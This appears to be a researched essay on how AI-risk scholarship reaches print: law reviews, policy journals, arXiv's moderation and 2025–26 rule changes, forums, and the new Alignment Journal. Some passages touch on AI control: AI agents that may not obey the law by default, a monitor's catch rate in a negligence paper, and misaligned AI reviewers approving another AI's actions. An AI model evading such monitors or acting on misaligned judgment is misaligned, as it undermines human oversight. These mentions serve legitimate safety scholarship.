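Cullen O'Keefe, research director at the non-profit Institute for Law & AI, first published the idea of law-following AI in forum posts that he collected in August 2022. Readers of *Law-Following AI 1* debated whether any set of laws was worth building into an AI, and O'Keefe replied that he meant some defined set of rules and had never argued that AI should follow every law.

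In the 2025 article, O'Keefe and three co-authors argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings should be designed to refuse illegal orders. They worry most about governments, because human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders that obedient AI agents might carry out, and immunity rules often protect the state and its officials from being sued afterwards. They would therefore place legal duties on the agents themselves, without making them legal persons. Earlier scholars imagined programmers translating statutes into code, but O'Keefe and colleagues reply that current models can already read and reason about laws written in ordinary language.

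They kept a whole part on alignment, in which they argue that agents won't obey the law by default and that the law is a more legitimate standard than values chosen by a developer. They also support a claim about the pace of progress with a coding benchmark on which the best score had risen from 1.9% to 64.6%. The article ends with a research agenda, and more than forty legal scholars, computer scientists and others met in August 2025 to work on it, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026). Because the institute employs O'Keefe, the workshop isn't independent evidence of the article's influence. Within weeks, an outside assessment, Hernandez Delgado's *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), examined both the legal basis and the technical feasibility of the proposal. A pair of referees might have written a similar report, but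 this one appeared as a preprint, too late to affect the printed text.

| Article | First public draft | Law review and print date | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weil | By February 2024 | Oregon, forthcoming 2027 | About three years |
| Salib and Goldstein | By 3 August 2024 | Virginia, June 2026 | 22 months |
| O'Keefe and colleagues | 2 May 2025 | Fordham, September 2025 | 4 months |

The last wait looks short partly because O'Keefe and colleagues dated their draft after the spring submission season, when a journal may already have offered to publish it.

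Other related work includes Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the Yale Journal on Regulation, and articles in the Washington University and Notre Dame law reviews that Salib and Goldstein cite. These examples don't show how often law reviews reject papers, because an author who submits to dozens of journals and publishes in one has usually been rejected or ignored by the rest, and nobody publishes a record of that.

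Law review articles benefit their authors slowly and indirectly. Salib joked that almost nobody reads them, "not even law professors". But lawyers and officials consult them when they need an argument, and courts sometimes cite them. Weil hopes that litigants will cite work like his to judges. Salib's best example is Lina Khan. He thinks her student article on monopoly in the Yale Law Journal led to her appointment as head of the Federal Trade Commission.

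### Peer-reviewed policy journals

Law reviews suit articles about what American law should be. A paper on treaties, forecasts or how companies manage risk may do better at a policy journal, where an editor sends it to two or three specialists for review. While a policy journal is considering a paper, the author can't submit it to another policy journal or a law review.

*Global Policy* covers problems that cross borders and published Bostrom's 2013 article on preventing existential risk. *Futures* takes interdisciplinary work on foresight, which helps authors writing about systems that don't exist yet. *Nature Machine Intelligence* has a mostly technical readership but also publishes on AI's effects on society. *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance* is the closest match by subject, but it is one of the newest, so fewer hiring committees will know it. The negligence paper might be reviewed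 best at *Risk Analysis*, where referees regularly work with probabilities and losses. One of them would very likely ask for the basis of the 90% figure.

In an online discussion among governance researchers, one experienced author recommended first trying the prestigious journals of one's own discipline, which in political science and international relations are *International Organization*, *International Security* and the *American Journal of Political Science*. He thought *Global Policy*, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *AI & Society* and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* were less prestigious but more interested in the subject. He chose journals by looking up where similar articles had appeared, and mentioned those articles in his letter to the editor. Another author had published in an international law journal through a special issue on technology, and suggested special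 issues as a way into journals that normally avoid the topic.

The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* has since published the survey that Salib and Goldstein quote. Grace and colleagues questioned the researchers in 2023, and the journal version came out in October 2025, which is a long delay for a forecast about AI.

The person who asked for this advice suspected that forums worked so well that governance researchers were posting there, or on blogs, to avoid a lengthy review. One person who replied generally favoured publishing quickly online, except for work already in academic form, such as a thesis chapter. Both treated skipping the journals as a choice, and neither mentioned journals rejecting the work, but a short exchange between a few people can't settle why researchers skip them.

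### A consensus paper in *Science*

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* appeared on 20 May 2024 in the Policy Forum section of *Science*, one of the two most prestigious general science journals. The article combines machine learning with regulation, liability and international politics. It is four pages long and reports no experiment or new method. Oxford's repository lists it as peer reviewed.

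Much of this paper's force comes from who signed it. Its 25 authors include three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize (Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao), the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. They also include Sören Mindermann, whose conceptual paper with Ngo and Chan appeared at ICLR the same year. In their own version, Bengio and colleagues call the text a "short consensus paper". Most submissions have unknown authors and must persuade by their evidence instead.

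The paper also appeared around the time of an AI safety summit in Seoul, where world leaders and AI companies met on 21 and 22 May. The Vector Institute's *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024) drew attention to the timing, and the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) listed authors whom journalists could interview. Few journals can offer that kind of readership, though in this case the universities' publicity and the authors' fame attracted many of the readers.

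*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, the first version of the paper, was publicly available in October 2023, seven months before the *Science* version, with a separate supplement on policy. This version opened with how much language models had improved since 2019. The *Science* version begins more cautiously, with the abilities that current systems still lack and the uncertainty about when they will gain them. The new abstract also notes that researchers disagree about how extreme risks would arise.

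The short format leaves out the reasoning behind its proposals. Bengio and colleagues ask companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, but don't explain why a third is the right share. They give only two sentences to robustness, the problem of AI behaving unpredictably in new situations. They also write that developers should be liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, including harms from powerful systems whose behaviour they can't predict.

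Weil could spend pages of a law review on how foreseeable AI harm must be for a company to be liable, a question that *Science* had room to cover in only a sentence. AI executives already talk about misaligned systems causing harm, so the harm is foreseeable in a general sense, but almost nobody could predict the particular way it will happen. A company's liability may depend on whether a court asks about the general harm or the particular way it happened.

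## Publishing without peer review: arXiv, forums and organisations' own sites

Bengio and colleagues had a version of their paper online seven months before *Science* published it. Many people who write on AI risk post a paper on arXiv, an essay on a forum or a report on their employer's website, and never submit it for peer review. But arXiv also screens submissions, and between October 2025 and May 2026 it became stricter about review articles, newcomers and machine-written text.

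### How a paper gets onto arXiv

A newcomer to arXiv needs an endorsement, which is a check that they belong to the research community. The endorser must have posted a certain number of papers in the same subject area between three months and five years earlier. arXiv asks the endorser to check only that the paper suits the subject and that its author knows the basic facts of the field, not to referee it. It advises newcomers to ask someone they know, or else to write to an author they cite, and it discourages sending the same request to many people.

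The author then picks a subject class. The main ones for AI risk are cs.LG (machine learning), cs.AI (artificial intelligence) and cs.CY (computers and society). One experienced author advised colleagues to put conceptual papers in cs.CY, and not to list deep learning papers under cs.AI alone. Authors can cross-list a paper in other classes so that more readers see it, but the moderators of each class will see it too.

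arXiv has no section for law or for philosophy in general. Even its first computer science archive opened only around April 1994, as that archive's founder recalls in *Moderating principles* (2022). Moderators may decline a paper written for a community that arXiv doesn't serve, which is an obvious danger for a cross-field paper.

arXiv's moderators are volunteers with the highest degree in their subject. They can move a paper to another subject category, or decline it because it lacks originality, significance or careful preparation. arXiv typically refuses opinion pieces, proposals for future research and very short work under its *Policies for specific content types*. Research agendas are common in AI risk research, and a moderator could easily call one a proposal for future research.

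An author can appeal arXiv's decision, but the result of the appeal is final and arXiv gives no detailed feedback (*Appealing a moderation decision*). Authors arXiv rejects may therefore have to guess what was wrong, whereas philosophy journals often send rejected authors a referee's report they can use to improve the paper.

### Papers that arXiv refused

In August 2022 Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, posted an analysis of grokking on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical alignment research. In grokking, a small neural network first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, abruptly learns the general rule. Nanda trained a network on clock-style addition, in which numbers wrap round after reaching a maximum, and showed that it had learned to add using trigonometry.

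Nanda printed the post to a PDF and submitted it to arXiv. The moderators refused it as a type of content they don't accept, which they listed as "Blog post". He then submitted a version typeset in LaTeX, the system that most arXiv authors use, which he had paid someone about $200 to produce. arXiv refused that too, without giving a reason. The subject is very unlikely to have been the problem, since it was ordinary machine learning and one of arXiv's own moderators apparently thought well of the content. The first attempt may have hurt the second, because arXiv warns authors to expect closer scrutiny after a refusal.

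In January 2023 Nanda and four co-authors posted a fuller paper based on the same work to arXiv, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, and ICLR, a leading peer-reviewed conference, published it that year. ICLR's referees accepted the work within a year of arXiv, which has no referees, turning down the earlier version as too much like a blog post.

arXiv also rejected a book-length series of posts by Steven Byrnes on the safety of AI systems that would learn and reason in the way a brain does. He had hired someone to turn the series into a PDF, and arXiv didn't say why it rejected it. Byrnes was reluctant to speculate, but listed as possible reasons the single-column text, the casual tone, some funny pictures, and content that was interdisciplinary "in a weird way". He put the PDF on the Open Science Framework, a free repository, instead, and was content with that.

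Other authors had no trouble posting to arXiv. One with 28 papers there had never had a delay and usually needed less than 15 minutes to submit. David Manheim, who writes for both journals and forums, had posted papers without a university affiliation, including one he later judged too poorly researched for arXiv. His experience conflicts with another author's complaint that moderators used to keep out AI safety work and were especially hard on independent researchers without doctorates.

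All these accounts come from people who chose to join online discussions, so nobody can work out a refusal rate from them. arXiv could calculate one, but Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tried to get data on the papers that moderators keep out and couldn't. Nanda's case shows that format and genre can keep a good paper off arXiv. It doesn't show hostility to AI risk as a subject, and Byrnes's case could be an example of either.

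### What it costs to turn a post into a paper

A post that already looks like a research article takes less than an hour to submit. Most posts need converting first, and a few authors have estimated how much work that took.

| Work | Effort before conversion | Cost of conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Rice and Manheim, on the case for research into highly reliable AI designs | Perhaps under 20 hours to write the post | 89 hours logged by Rice, plus 20 to 60 by Manheim |
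| Manheim and Garrabrant, on Goodhart's law | Much thinking, and about 50 hours of discussion | About 100 hours |
| A project on modelling AI risk scenarios | 1,000 to 3,000 hours | A few dozen hours of editing, for about $2,000 |

The paper in the top row began as a forum post by Issa Rice. Manheim estimated that converting it took close to 150 hours, which was more than he had expected and over seven times as long as Rice spent writing the post. That ratio exaggerates the burden a little, because Rice had done most of the reading and thinking during an earlier project. Much of the extra time also improved the work. Manheim thought the new text, figures and citations added something, unlike the change to a more scholarly style and the struggle with margins.

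Manheim's other paper was about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. He expanded a post by Scott Garrabrant to cover the points where he disagreed. Both papers involved further research as well as reformatting, which is probably why arXiv accepted them.

One participant in the same discussion suggested that work that took less than 300 hours usually shouldn't go on arXiv. Manheim's papers don't fit that rule very well. The Goodhart paper took far fewer hours of dedicated work, and he thought the exposure it got was well worth the effort.

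### The rule on reviews and position papers

arXiv's rule that computer science reviews and position papers must first pass peer review dates from 31 October 2025. Under *Attention Authors*, a journal or a conference must have accepted the paper, and authors have to prove it. arXiv's computer science section was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, 404 Media reported, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies". Language models had made such papers easy to produce, and volunteer moderators had to read them.

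arXiv described this as stricter enforcement rather than a new policy. Review articles and position papers had never been on its list of accepted content, according to The Decoder, but moderators had let some in at their discretion. Other sections may adopt the same practice if they get a similar flood.

Elazar and Antoniak tested the reasoning behind the rule. They used a language model to sort computer science papers by title and abstract into reviews, including position papers, and other research. They then estimated the share of abstracts that were machine-written using Pangram, the detector NeurIPS used on its position papers. In 2025 the share was 43.3% for reviews and 23.3% for other research. But reviews are much rarer, and they estimate that arXiv received about 4,800 machine-written reviews that year, compared with about 26,800 machine-written papers of other kinds.

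Elazar and Antoniak conclude that the rule makes little sense as a way of saving moderators' time. That goes a bit far, because a moderator may find it harder to judge a survey in a minute or two than a paper with a result, and the estimates are for abstracts. When they ran Pangram on the full texts of papers whose abstracts it had flagged, it flagged only 57.9% of them. But their figures do show that the rule covers more human-written reviews than reviews it is aimed at. They put the number of reviews in 2025 at about 12,000, of which the rule is aimed at 4,800 and people wrote some 7,000 themselves.

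*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) makes a more theoretical objection. Suppose an AI gives the wrong answer to some question, and 30 papers out of 100 repeat it. The other 70 are researched carefully, and 80% of them are right, so 56 papers contradict the AI and 44 agree with it. A summary that follows the majority will be correct. But suppose reviewers also rely on AI, and accept every paper that agrees with it but only half of those that contradict it. Then 44 papers with the wrong answer are published and only 28 with the right one, so the summary is wrong.

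More generally, let s be the share of papers that copy the AI, q the chance that a careful author is right, and r the chance that reviewers accept a dissenting paper. The majority is right only if s < 1 − 1/(q(1 + r)). If q is 80%, the limit on s is 37.5% for a server without review. If the server requires review and r is a half, the reviewers' bias lowers the limit to about 17%. The model is very simple. Good readers don't count papers like votes, and arXiv requires review for only two kinds of paper. But the model does describe a real worry for people who argue for unpopular views about AI, who now need referees' approval to post those kinds of paper on arXiv.

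### Which papers the rule keeps out

Cross-field authors have more reason to worry about the rule than most computer scientists. Elazar and Antoniak classified 49.2% of the papers in cs.CY as reviews or position papers, compared with 15.8% in cs.AI, 5.7% in cs.LG and 2.4% in computer vision. When they grouped papers by topic, using labels from the scholarly catalogue OpenAlex, "Safety Research" had the highest share of such papers, at 59.7%, although that label isn't specific to AI risk.

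The most exposed subject class is therefore cs.CY, where authors were told to put conceptual papers. Still, it won't lose half its papers, because some in the sample had already passed peer review when their authors posted them. The Decoder also reported that research papers on the social impacts of technology are unaffected. This follows from *Attention Authors*, which covers only review articles and position papers. This exemption helps researchers who measure how AI agents affect a labour market, but not those who argue that a government should license those agents.

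A contact at arXiv told Elazar and Antoniak that the first check uses only the title and abstract, and that a human moderator then decides about any paper it flags. The hypothetical negligence paper looks like research if its abstract starts with the monitor's catch rate and the threshold of 40% above which the monitor is worth buying, but like a position paper if it starts by saying what courts should do. If the authors are sending it to ICML's position track, they also have to put "Position" in the title.

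Authors in that track now have to wait for ICML's decision, about three months after submission, before posting on arXiv. Workshop acceptance probably won't qualify, since the rule requires a journal or a conference. An offer from a law review probably won't either, because students choose the articles.

This rule would have made it harder to post some well-known papers on arXiv. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann later treated their paper as a position paper, and if moderators had done so from the start, it would have stayed off arXiv until ICLR accepted it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* might have counted as a proposal for future research because it set out problems for other people to solve.

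Authors can still post elsewhere. Lawyers already use SSRN and philosophers use PhilArchive. The Stanford Digital Repository invited Stanford's computer scientists to deposit the papers that arXiv no longer takes, and gives each one a permanent identifier. SocArXiv, a server for the social sciences, was less reliable, and for part of the winter of 2025–26 neither it nor arXiv accepted unreviewed essays on AI risk. Its director, Cohen (2026), reports that for about three months from November 2025 SocArXiv turned away papers on AI topics, including "theories about the future of AI", to relieve its moderators, though it made exceptions for some empirical social science.

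### Endorsement and machine-written text in 2026

Until January 2026, a first-time author with an email address from a university or research institute usually got an endorsement automatically. According to arXiv's *latest news* page, an institutional address alone stopped being enough on 21 January. Mathematics had made the change in December, and *Math Endorsement* states that an author there needs both an institutional address and an earlier paper. Authors who don't qualify automatically have to find an endorser. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the aim was to stop a growing number of fraudulent submissions, according to Library Learning Space (2026).

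In *The Hidden Costs of Gatekeeping in Open Science*, Wang (2026) counted first-time arXiv submitters each week from July 2024 to April 2026. Relative to all submissions, their number fell after the change by 13.3% overall, 21.4% in computer science and 48.7% in economics. Daily figures for computer science dropped abruptly by about 20% on 21 January, so the October rule on position papers is unlikely to be the main cause.

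Wang argues that the change had the largest effect in fields where people have few co-authors and therefore know few possible endorsers. The figures for whole disciplines don't fit this well. Mathematicians had the fewest co-authors, 2.4 on average, but the number of newcomers to mathematics fell by only about 6%. Quantitative biologists and computer scientists had almost the same average, around 14, but the fall in quantitative biology was more than twice as large as in computer science.

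The count also doesn't distinguish honest newcomers from the fraudulent ones arXiv wanted to stop. It covers uploaders rather than authors, so a newcomer isn't counted if an experienced co-author uploads their joint paper. A lawyer who writes with a machine learning researcher can solve the endorsement problem by having the researcher upload the paper. A lawyer or philosopher who writes alone will have to ask someone for an endorsement, possibly a stranger.

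The third change concerns text written by language models. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit text they obviously haven't checked, 404 Media reported. The evidence has to be "incontrovertible", such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist or, as CERN Courier (2026) adds, a model-written note to fill in the real numbers. Authors may use language models if they report any significant use and don't list the model as an author.

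Anna Abalkina, who studies research fraud, welcomed the ban because it is aimed mainly at paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers) rather than at legitimate authors, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*. The ban still matters to honest researchers who write across fields, because arXiv holds each author responsible for the whole text, and an engineer may not notice that a court case in the legal half of her paper is invented.

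### Forums, organisations and laboratories

Authors can publish on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which are run by the same people and share software. Anyone can read the Alignment Forum, but only members can post there directly. Members can also promote other people's LessWrong posts to it. Commenters often find mistakes, and they can keep arguing for years, but nobody has to check a post and its author doesn't have to reply. LessWrong also runs an annual review in which users reassess posts from an earlier year, so a few posts get a second, more considered judgement.

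Forum posts add little to an academic CV, and people outside the community may never come across them. A former consultant who prepared evidence summaries for industry and government recalled that they almost always left out anything that Google Scholar and similar databases didn't index.

Organisations also publish long reports on their own sites or as shared documents. One of the most influential is a draft that Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, released in September 2020 on when AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She used biology as a guide to estimate how much computation training such a system would take, and then asked when somebody could pay for it.

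One of Cotra's "biological anchors" is a human lifetime. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a person takes about 10^9 seconds (32 years) to become a skilled adult, then learning takes about 10^24 operations. Another anchor is all the computation done by nervous systems during evolution, which she put at around 10^41 operations. She weighted the anchors and arrived at a median date of about 2050. In 2022 she revised this to about 2040.

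The two anchors differ by a factor of 10^17, so the result depends heavily on the weights. To check them, a journal would have needed referees in neuroscience, evolutionary biology, machine learning and the economics of computer chips. Instead, the checking happened in public. Yudkowsky, for instance, argued in 2021 that knowing how much computation a brain or evolution used helps very little in predicting how people will build AI, and Cotra's colleagues answered him. Later forecasters built on her model. Cotra didn't submit the report to a journal, so its absence from journals isn't evidence that an editor would have rejected it.

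AI companies also publish much of their safety research on their own websites. Since 2021, Anthropic's interpretability team has released long interactive articles in its series, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. The team's lead, Chris Olah, had earlier co-founded *Distill*, a peer-reviewed online journal for similar articles. *Distill* stopped publishing in 2021, partly because its volunteer editors were exhausted. They predicted that most such articles would be self-published in future.

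Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on one article in the series, about how networks store more concepts than they have neurons, and published their remarks and replications with the text. Such comments can be as thorough as peer review, but the company picks the reviewers and decides whether to have any. It also decides which results to release, and outsiders often can't repeat an experiment on a model whose internals only the company can access. Publishing in a journal would help more with the lack of independent review than with selective release or replication.

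### Whether to submit at all

David Krueger, a machine learning professor, thought that too many alignment researchers outside universities and AI companies were content to post on forums. In his simplified account of several conversations with them, he told them to write up their work properly and submit it to machine learning conferences. They replied that this was a lot of work, and that they already knew everyone they wanted to talk to. Krueger asked about the people they didn't know, who might have useful expertise and were becoming more interested in safety. They conceded the point, but said they didn't know how to write such papers and had no time or motivation to learn.

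He concluded, half-seriously, that funders should pay only for work that outsiders can read and assess. He also suggested, by his own account cynically, that researchers who don't publish protect themselves from competition, because newcomers have to come and talk to them and nobody more skilled turns up to outdo them. Several people objected. One noted that forum posts are free to read, while many journals charge. Another thought it much more likely that people exaggerate the drawbacks of academic publishing because the process is boring.

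Byrnes objected that, for some people, getting results into a machine learning conference would halve the time left for research and for explaining it to fellow specialists. They would lose even more if they began choosing topics to suit conferences. He agreed that somebody should address outsiders, but thought that alignment researchers in computer science departments were already doing so and would continue. He compared the specialists to climate modellers, who he thought should spend most of their time building better models and should talk to each other in their own jargon.

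He used himself as an example. In two years of full-time work on alignment, he hadn't written a peer-reviewed paper about it, yet he believed that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than would have if he had spent the same effort on journal articles. When he contacted a peer-reviewed paper's author, he sometimes learned that he might be the first person to read the paper closely, apart from the author's collaborators and the referees.

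Manheim replied that Byrnes was unusually good at approaching people, and had a doctorate, which many younger researchers lack. He mainly argued that publication is a public good. The author puts in the effort, but most of the benefit goes to others, who can find the work, build on it or correct it. If authors weigh only their own effort and benefit, they will publish too little. He also suspected that much of what feels like progress on a forum would fail review, because someone had done it before or because the author hadn't thought it through.

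The argument about public goods is weaker than it looks, because research is also a public good and time spent on margins and citations is taken from it. Byrnes could accept everything Manheim says about who benefits and still think that the world gains more from another month of his research. Byrnes also pointed out that academics have a bias towards publishing. Papers bring grants, jobs and status, so academics split their results into too many papers and oversell each one. Manheim agreed that this happens. Their main disagreement is about how many useful outsiders a published paper attracts, and neither had figures for that.

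Manheim's case seems strongest for people early in their careers, who have no reputation to attract readers and may never have had a stranger look for flaws in their work. Byrnes's case is strongest for someone whose subject no conference covers.

The conversations are also some of the most direct evidence about why this research stayed out of journals. In Krueger's account, the researchers say they were busy and saw little to gain. They don't mention being rejected by an editor or expecting to be. Krueger was arguing against them and reconstructed the conversations from memory, but Byrnes, who disagreed with Krueger, gave much the same reason.

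As a less demanding option, Manheim suggested posting a paper on arXiv first, sending it to a journal for the referees' comments, and then deciding whether to finish the process. This still works for a paper that reports an experiment or a proof, but since October 2025 arXiv has required position papers to complete peer review before they are posted.

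## The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal has existed since October 2026 and serves alignment researchers who found other journals and conferences too much trouble. It is peer-reviewed, archival and open-access. It pays its reviewers, one of whom writes a short guide to each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses, which is published with the paper. The journal welcomes several kinds of cross-field paper, but mostly not those on law and policy.

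The founders first said that submissions would open in April at the earliest. In September they began inviting selected papers, and on 22 October they opened submissions to everyone, as MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal*. At that time the homepage listed four papers under review and no published ones.

### Who runs it and who pays

Two managing editors started the journal and run its operations. They are Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, and Dan MacKinlay, who used to work at Data61, Australia's national information technology laboratory. Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions. Most are computer scientists, mathematicians or statisticians. One, Seth Lazar, is a philosopher, and none is a lawyer. Seven advisers, including Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind and the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, help with strategy but don't normally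 handle papers.

The Alignment Journal's parent organisation is Principles of Intelligence, which also runs a fellowship that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, is paying for the first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also contributed money, and Riedel's employer provides in-kind support. The founders expect the journal to become an independent non-profit eventually.

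### Why a journal

Before the launch, the founders of the Alignment Journal reviewed the existing venues and found problems with each. They consider traditional journals slow, expensive and conservative, with editors who often don't know the alignment literature. In their view, machine learning conferences overvalue short-term performance gains and rely on a rushed, restricted pool of reviewers. Workshops filter papers poorly and don't formally publish them. Forums are very fast, but experts often read only the most popular posts closely.

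The founders give no figures for any of this, and they don't claim that journals routinely reject alignment papers. The count of safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS partly supports them, since very few were on agent foundations, which is central to the new journal's scope. But that may only be because few people submitted such work, and interpretability researchers already have somewhere to publish.

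Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, but the founders chose a journal because they didn't want authors to wait for a yearly deadline and thought a meeting would distract from reviewing. A conference can recruit reviewers from among the people submitting, but this matters less to editors who want reviewers from neighbouring disciplines. The founders accept that deadlines make people work faster, and hope to get the same effect with bonuses for reviewers and periodic awards for authors.

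Another publication reached similar conclusions a week after the launch. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) used to review all its papers once a year, for a conference. On 29 October it announced that it would take submissions all year round. Its editors had found that when they assigned every reviewer at once, they chose people for availability instead of expertise. They kept the conference, where authors will present papers that the journal has already accepted.

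### From submission to decision

Authors can submit to the Alignment Journal at any time and in any format, but they first have to post a preprint under their own names on arXiv, SSRN, PhilPapers or one of two other servers. The journal makes exceptions for papers that the appropriate server doesn't allow, which should cover position papers that arXiv won't post before acceptance. A senior editor either handles the paper or recruits an action editor to lead the review.

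Under the founders' plan, a paper that passes the first check goes on the public homepage, where any researcher can volunteer to review it. Editors judge volunteers by their expertise, as they would any other reviewer. When the Alignment Journal opened, three of its four listed papers needed two reviewers each and the other needed three. The editors had filled three of those nine places.

Public listing could help cross-field papers in particular, because the one person who knows both fields may be someone the editor has never heard of. The disadvantage is that if a paper disappears from the list and is never published, people can guess that the editors rejected it. The editors are also testing language models as a way to find reviewers. A model can connect researchers who work on similar problems but don't cite each other, and an editor can easily ignore a bad suggestion.

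Reviewers for the Alignment Journal can see who wrote a paper, because the founders think preprints and language models have made it hopeless to hide authors' names. They may be right, but showing names could give famous authors an advantage, as it did at the WSDM conference. Reviewers stay anonymous unless the paper is accepted, in which case the journal publishes their names by default. The founders acknowledge that a reviewer could therefore unjustly get a good paper rejected without being exposed.

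Authors and reviewers may use language models freely, unlike authors in the NeurIPS position paper track. The editors plan to buy a specialised AI report on each paper, for about $30, and show it to reviewers once they have submitted their own. The Alignment Journal cites a trial at the 2026 AAAI conference, where each of 22,977 papers got one AI review. People surveyed afterwards rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, including detecting technical errors. The AI reviews were weaker at assessing novelty and significance. An AI report might catch a mistake in a part of a cross-field paper that no human reviewer understood.

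### The reviewer abstract

The Alignment Journal plans to print a "reviewer abstract" (now called a review summary) with each accepted paper, next to the authors' own abstract. Most journals keep their referees' reports private, so readers learn only that a paper was accepted. One reviewer writes the summary, drawing on the whole discussion, and explains what the paper adds, its weaknesses and who should read it. Authors can ask for changes, and they can withdraw the paper if they can't agree on the wording.

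The founders tried this at ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference run by their sister organisation ILIAD. One paper there, by Abram Demski, was about updateless decision theory, which is related to the functional decision theory that Schwarz had criticised as a referee. Demski tried to supply the definition of a "fair" decision problem that Schwarz had found lacking.

Demski's reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, thought the definition could be useful beyond updateless theory. But he warned readers that Demski had designed the framework to prove results about that theory, which makes it less useful for choosing between the theory and its rivals. Schwarz raised a similar objection but had to publish it separately, whereas Herrmann's appears with the paper.

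Readers could also learn from a reviewer abstract which parts of a cross-field paper nobody checked. For example, a machine learning reviewer of the negligence paper could write that the experiment was sound but that no lawyer had looked at the cases.

### What reviewers earn

The founders published a tentative pay formula for reviewers. A reviewer gets $100 plus $20 a page, and the editor doubles this for an excellent review. The reviewer gets another $100 for each week they finish before the four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. For a 20-page paper, a reviewer would get $500, or $1,000 for an excellent review, before any bonuses for speed or the abstract.

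| | Standard review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, with abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay: $100 + (20 × $20) | $500 | $500 |
| Bonus for excellence | – | $500 |
| Bonus for speed | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | – | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

Two standard reviews and one excellent one would cost $2,700, close to the $3,000 a paper that the founders consider reasonable. They point out that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. But the formula makes long papers expensive to review. One standard review of an 80-page article would cost $1,700 even without a speed bonus, and the founders admit that editors watching their budget would favour short papers. That could disadvantage cross-field authors, who need space to explain each field to readers from the other.

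ODYSSEY was cheaper, at roughly $850 per paper. It offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for the reviewer abstract, and papers averaged two and a half reviews at about $300 each. Authors and reviewers had very few conflicts over the abstracts. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer authors after the conference. The founders of the Alignment Journal recognise that the conference deadline may have motivated reviewers more than the money did. They also hadn't yet paid anyone or asked participants what they thought of the payments.

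Cotton and colleagues provide better evidence from a trial at a medical journal, where they offered some reviewers $250 and others nothing. Half of those offered money completed a review, compared with 42% of the others, and their reviews took about a day less. Editors rated the two groups' reviews about equally good. A researcher writing on the blog NeuroDojo (2025) notes that about a third of the reviews received no rating, and questions whether such small gains are worth the cost. With three reviewers per paper, a journal that reviewed 1,000 papers a year would spend $750,000. The Alignment Journal's payments might work better because they are larger and reward quality directly, but the trial didn't test a bonus for quality.

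### What it accepts

The editors of the Alignment Journal want claims whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". A theorem can meet this test, and so can a conceptual argument that is "precise enough to be wrong". The editors welcome experiments that test such a claim and would like more negative results, including failed attempts to formalise an idea.

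| Editors' position | Kinds of work |
|---|---|
| Especially welcome | Decision theory, game theory and agent foundations; moral philosophy, including metaethics; mechanism design and social choice; multi-agent systems; causal inference; probability and statistics; learning theory and information theory; computational mechanics, dynamical systems and statistical physics; rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in frontier AI systems |
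| Review unlikely for now | Societal impacts, ethics and governance of AI; human–AI interaction; cognitive science and mathematical psychology; security engineering and the handling of model weights |
| Desk rejection | Benchmarks and datasets; tests of what models can or tend to do, without a theoretical or conceptual advance; interpretability findings with no formal claim about what they can establish; training techniques that lack a principle and rest mainly on performance; attacks and defences that ignore theory; agenda and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution; surveys without deep synthesis |

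Papers that reach reviewers must be correct, deepen the understanding of intelligent systems, and be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. They don't need to be strictly new, because the editors also accept work that brings ideas together or translates them between fields. This should help cross-field authors, whose referees often find each half of a paper unoriginal.

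One paper already under review combines voting theory with AI safety. It examines when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI's actions if the reviewers may be misaligned. Roughly, a rule that approves an action despite up to k objections is safe only if the human's interests are still a weighted sum of the remaining reviewers' interests after any k reviewers are removed. Another listed paper surveys 23 methods of controlling superintelligent AI, focusing on their limitations, so the editors evidently don't reject all surveys.

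The negligence paper could be submitted only with most of its legal analysis removed. The editors are unlikely to take papers on governance questions for now, such as whether a court should call the company careless. They might be interested in a philosophical version on why a monitor's catch rate is an inaccurate measure of its value, if it presented a general result.

The same problem affects proposals for liability rules, licensing or treaties, even when they depend on technical facts. Researchers making such proposals still have to choose between a cross-field conference such as AIES, a position-paper track, and a law or policy journal that may have nobody to check the experiments. The editors say the journal's scope partly reflects the board's expertise and will develop as the board grows, so adding a good legal scholar might change this more than a new policy would.

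Philosophers may also find the scope narrower than it looks. When a reader asked about very speculative philosophy, a founder replied that even a slight impression of softness could hurt a new technical journal.

### Risks and objections

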